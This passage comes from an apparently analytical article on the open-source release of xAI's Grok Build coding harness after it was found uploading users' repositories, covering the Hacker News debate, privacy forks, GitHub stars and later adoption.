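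Gergely also predicted that xAI would sell fewer enterprise subscriptions and would have to offer very high usage limits and charge far less for its API than OpenAI and Anthropic do. The prediction about limits has held up poorly, since TechSpot reported in November that users were complaining about cuts to them. Low prices would prove little either way, because he put Grok 4.5 at 60 to 70 per cent cheaper than comparable models before the incident had any effect on sales. His prediction about enterprise subscriptions remains untested.

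Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the technology research firm The Futurum Group, said that publishing the source afterwards "isn't a substitute for provable security controls". He blamed customers' security practices as well as xAI. He argued that companies give coding agents standing access to source code, passwords and infrastructure but manage them like ordinary programming tools. He wants companies to treat an agent as a "non-human identity", the security term for a program with its own access rights.

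Controls of that kind would have prevented the worst of the reported cases, because an agent confined to one project folder cannot upload SSH keys from the home directory. But they would not necessarily have protected a company's source code. The agent needs the repository to do its work, and in July the harness sent the repository to the same server as the prompts.

### The argument on Hacker News

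skp1995's thread received 530 points in 18 hours. Much of it was about Musk's politics, so the general mood is a poor guide to what programmers thought of the code. skp1995 seems to have been involved in the release. Asked whether the code compiled, skp1995 answered that "we tested" it before posting.

The best-known objection in the thread came from a user called GodelNumbering, who wrote, "This is not the right thing, this is the tactical thing." The user argued that a company with a bad reputation, a recent scandal and, by the user's estimate, less than 1 per cent of the market had few other options. Another user replied that the tactical thing is sometimes also the right thing. A third compared the release to what the business writer Ben Thompson calls a strategy credit, a choice that makes a company look good and requires little sacrifice.

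One commenter said they knew nobody who would still trust Grok Build and that they were now wary of Cursor too. Another replied that nobody had to trust Grok Build, because anyone could audit the code.

One user objected to xAI's install command, which downloads a script and runs it immediately, as "unauditable trust in XAI". A defender suggested saving the script and reading it first, but another user pointed out that xAI's server could send different scripts to different people. The script also downloads a compiled program that may not match the published source. The only reply in the exchange that addressed both problems was "Just build it", meaning that users could compile the published source themselves.

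### Whether open code would have exposed the uploads

The main argument for open harnesses is that a company cannot easily hide an upload function in code that anyone can read. Altman had made this argument against Musk, and several people in the thread agreed with it. One was glad that AI companies were open-sourcing their agents, citing Codex, Kimi Code and now Grok Build. Another told a critic of xAI to avoid Claude Code too, because its source was still closed.

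Outsiders found the uploads and learned to block them without the source code. Using a free proxy, cereblab detected the uploads while Grok Build was still closed source. On 14 July, the day before the release, Hyrax (2026) was already recommending wetlink's protective settings and test script.

If xAI had published the code in May, someone might have noticed the repository uploads sooner, though nobody would have read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to read the 844,530 lines Willison counted. A commenter named gidellav counted 1,318,853 lines, probably including blank lines and comments, and 182 outside libraries that the project uses directly. Most of those libraries' code is not in the repository, so auditing the whole program would mean reading even more.

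gidellav called the code "slop", meaning careless AI output, and others doubted that anyone had designed it at all. One reply was that people underestimate how much code a harness needs. Codex is larger still, so size alone does not suggest that xAI was trying to bury anything.

About an hour after the thread opened, a user called lifthrasiir linked to a file and asked whether it was the infamous upload routine. lifthrasiir was not sure it was sinister, and added that xAI might have filtered the code before publishing it.

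lifthrasiir and Willison knew what they were looking for, and a reader in May would not have. But anyone checking where the program sends data would probably have come across a folder called `upload` that contained code for Google Cloud. Public code would therefore quite likely have shortened the two months between the launch and the discovery. It would not have replaced the capture, because xAI's servers decided whether the upload ran.

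AI models make a large codebase easier to review. One commenter thought nobody could tackle Grok Build's code without an AI model, and another replied that this was no problem because they had several. A sceptic asked whether an AI company might use its own models to write malicious code that AI auditors would miss. Nobody offered evidence that xAI had done this. Hiding malicious code in a public release would be risky, since people can check it with models from several companies and check it again when better ones come out. A more ordinary risk is that a model searches for the wrong words and reports that it found nothing.

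Readers also lack a shared place to report what they find. A commenter noticed that xAI had disabled the repository's issue tracker and discussion page. In September, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed no open issues for Grok Build, compared with 30 for the code behind X's "For You" feed and 80 for Grok-1, but that count doesn't measure how many faults people have found. Someone who finds a suspicious function has to write about it elsewhere or report it privately through the bug bounty, so later readers may never hear of it.

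One user in the thread offered a way to run Grok Build in a Docker sandbox, an isolated environment that logs every network request the user's rules allow or block. This lets people observe what the program does as well as read its code. In July, the log would have helped only with very large repositories, parts of which went directly to Google.

### What a release under pressure shows

An action is evidence of a company's intentions if a company with worse intentions would have acted differently. By 15 July, almost any company in xAI's position would have had good reason to publish. xAI faced angry users and a rival with an open agent, and its chief executive had publicly promised to release the code.

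xAI also gave up little by publishing the harness, which by default uses models that xAI charges for. One commenter called the release "sly marketing" for that reason, though another pointed out that Claude Code and Codex also run on their makers' paid models. A third asked what the release offered that Codex's public harness did not; if it offered very little, xAI gave away few secrets.

Another user wondered whether xAI had already planned the release and brought it forward. The release would then look less like a reaction, but the tests that failed to compile suggest little preparation.

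xAI's conduct after the release is better evidence. The company has a mixed record of keeping public code up to date, and one commenter asked whether Grok Build would be "as open source as their timeline algorithm". According to SpaceXAI's page in September, the company had updated the feed code and Grok Build that week, but had not updated its collection of Grok's chat prompts since November 2025, eight months before it released Grok 4.5. Brethof AI found in October that new copies of Grok Build were still appearing every few weeks. These continued updates count slightly in xAI's favour, because it could have quietly stopped once news coverage faded.

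Commenters in the thread also argued about the company's intentions in uploading the code. A user, mlindner, defended the company, writing, "That was a mistake and they deleted all the data." Outsiders have not been able to confirm the deletion. When someone asked how a company could upload repositories by accident, mlindner said that a naive implementation would send everything in the current directory.

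Engineers deliberately built the manifest and upload queue in version 0.2.93. They may still have made a mistake by misjudging what users would accept or by not thinking about secrets.

Someone else suggested that the program might have uploaded the directory to let the servers work with it faster, but said only xAI's staff would know. One user noticed that Grok Build no longer replied within milliseconds after the uploads were turned off. This was one person's impression, however, and a new model was attracting users that week, so busier servers would explain the slowdown equally well. The storage bucket's name also suggests that it held session records rather than a cache.

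The code is useful whatever xAI's motives were. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so xAI can stop publishing new versions but cannot withdraw permission to use those already released. A developer who had reported six bugs on the first day of trying to run Grok Build from scripts wrote that having the source would make it easier to tell odd but intended behaviour from a fault. Tech Dev Notes compares each new copy of the code with the last, and users could learn from these comparisons that `/privacy` does not change the trace setting.

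### The forks

Most of the early forks added features or connected Grok Build to other companies' models. A few dealt with privacy.

| Fork | What it changes | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| gork-build | Removes usage reporting, fixes data retention at "opt out", blocks xAI's updates | 16 July |
| grok-build-archival | Adds a Windows script that disables telemetry | 16 July |
| open-grok | Opens the tool to every model provider | 16 July |
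| grok-build-desktop | Adds a desktop window | 16 July |
| omg | Chooses among providers by type of task | 20 July |
| Medley | Adds other providers and keeps their credentials separate | 6 August |

A commenter in skp1995's thread compared gork-build to VSCodium, a version of Microsoft's code editor that volunteers build without Microsoft's telemetry. The comparison works for usage reporting, which a fork can remove from the program, but less well for data retention, which still depends on xAI's servers if the user runs Grok models.

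Blocking xAI's updates also means missing security fixes unless the fork's developer copies them over. A privacy fork whose developer stopped maintaining it in July would lack the sandbox changes that xAI made later.

Medley, developed by ImL1s, is the best documented of the forks. It lets people sign in with a ChatGPT account, use most other providers, or run a local model without a key. It stores each provider's credentials separately. If a user mistypes the setting that controls how to log in to a model, Medley won't use that model, rather than trying another credential.

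ImL1s also disabled automatic updates because the updater inherited from xAI would have replaced Medley with the official program. Medley's installer downloads a compiled program and compares its SHA-256 hash with a published list. This check can detect a damaged download, but not a program built from different code.

On 16 July a commenter asked xAI to stop force-pushing, which means replacing the published history with a different one. A force-push can remove the older version from the public history, which matters to anyone who wants to compare versions. Medley keeps an unmodified copy of xAI's code on a separate branch and updates it by "fast-forward", which Git can do only when the original project adds new commits on top of the old ones. If Medley's description was accurate in August, xAI had probably stopped force-pushing by then.

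omg, short for "oh-my-grok", began as a fork and soon called itself an independent project. The user provides a key for one or more model companies and asks for a category such as "code" or "quick", and omg picks the best model available from a ranked list. It needs no Grok login. Its developer still planned to copy selected improvements from xAI.

On 6 August Medley had three stars on GitHub. omg had none on 20 July, when it was a few days old at most. Star counts this low are weak evidence about quality, but an upload hidden in a project with so few users could go unnoticed for a long time. It is not known whether any of the forks still had an active developer in December. The sceptic predicted that they would all fail within a year, a period that ends in July 2027. Another commenter doubted that people would settle on one fork, since anyone can now ask an AI model to make a private version.

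### Stars

Grok Build gained 12,100 stars in under 20 hours, or more than 600 an hour. By about 10 September, SpaceXAI's page showed 26,662, so the rest had arrived over some eight weeks at about 11 an hour. Nearly half of the stars came on the first day, when few people could have done more than browse the repository.

A repository also keeps its stars after people lose interest in it. xAI last updated the Grok-1 repository in August 2024, but it has 52,211 stars, almost twice as many as Grok Build.

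The number of people who reported specific findings from the code is a better measure of scrutiny, and it is small. They were Willison, Elliot Arledge (on the tests), yage.ai (on the commits), Tech Dev Notes, The Stochastic Parrot, and a handful of commenters and fork developers. Press coverage can make the number look larger. For example, the InfoQ article that Huxiu republished cites Willison's post and repeats his line count and his findings about the prompts, the borrowed tools and the upload code.

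### Use and adoption after July

By the autumn, some publications were treating Grok Build as an ordinary product. In *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build*, a guide that Engadget published on 7 September, Wankhede (2026) told readers they would want a paid plan for heavy use. In an October review, Brethof AI recommended the tool and listed its open licence first among the advantages. Brethof AI criticised the unpublished usage allowance and the refusal of outside contributions, but did not mention the July uploads.

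Some developers had never stopped using Grok Build. In July one commenter called it a shame that xAI had taken private data, but also praised the model and the "butter smooth" harness. Another, a self-described anti-Musk zealot, was paying for a subscription. Their reasons were quality, speed and price, which suggests that the release was not why they stayed. Others preferred to use Grok's models through Pi, a small open-source harness, which avoids running xAI's program but still sends requests to xAI's servers.

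One person in the thread suspected that xAI was about to retire Grok Build, since companies often open a product's code before they abandon it. That was wrong at least through October, when version 1.0.65 came out. SpaceX later gave the name to Cursor as well, a product that another commenter said had cost it $60 billion. It probably would not have done so if it thought the July incident had ruined the name.

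There is little evidence that companies banned Grok Build. An anonymous commenter said that their employer, one of the 100 largest American companies, had asked for Grok models to be removed from its version of Cursor for "security" reasons. The commenter did not mention the uploads and was describing a different product. Gergely thought Grok Build's handling of secrets was reason enough for any sensible company to ban it. Some may have done so without this becoming public, since companies seldom announce which tools their staff may not use.

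Evidence of new business adoption is no better. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, offers a ready-made installation of Grok Build that sends requests to DigitalOcean's own servers, where customers can choose among models from several companies. The installation's web page is dated 6 November 2026, but it calls Grok Build a beta and leads with GPT-5.5, which was several months old by then. The actual date may be 11 June, which Americans write as 6/11. If so, DigitalOcean added the tool before the incident, and people could already use it with other companies' models before xAI opened the code.

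There is little sign that the release changed what other vendors do. OpenAI had already made Codex's harness public. Claude Code was still closed-source in July, but it had sent no repository bundle in cereblab's comparison, so Anthropic was under much less pressure to publish than xAI had been.
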